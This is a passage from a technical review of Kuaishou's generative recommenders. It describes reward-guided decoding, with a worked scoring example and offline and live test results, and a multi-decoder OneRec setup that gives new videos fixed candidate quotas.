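Other developers at Kuaishou went further in the direction of using the reward only at serving time. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, leave a live-streaming recommender unchanged and let a small reward model guide its search. At each step, the score of a candidate code is

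log P + (1/β) log [c / (1 − c)]

where P is the recommender's probability for the code and c is the predicted chance of a click. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied to one code at a time. Suppose two codes have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 and predicted click rates of 5% and 10%. At β = 1 the second code narrowly wins, with −5.19 against −5.25. At β = 2 the first wins, with −3.77 against −4.09. Unlike selection at the end, this can rescue a promising video before the search discards it. Developers can also change the goal without retraining the recommender.

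In an offline comparison, guided search raised the predicted click rate by 3.2% and GRPO raised it by 1.9%. Both lowered the hit rate among 604 candidates from 82.7% to 82.3%. In a two-week live test, guided search raised the click rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69% over the system in use. Yang and colleagues report no live comparison with GRPO, so it isn't clear whether guided search would also get more real clicks than GRPO.

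*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes Kuaishou's Brazilian app, which still runs ranking and re-ranking stages after its generative model. The developers added separate decoders for watch time, shares and new videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. The quota gives new videos a place among the candidates even before they have any feedback. In a seven-day live test, time in the app rose by 0.37%, and the measure for new videos rose by 2.09%.
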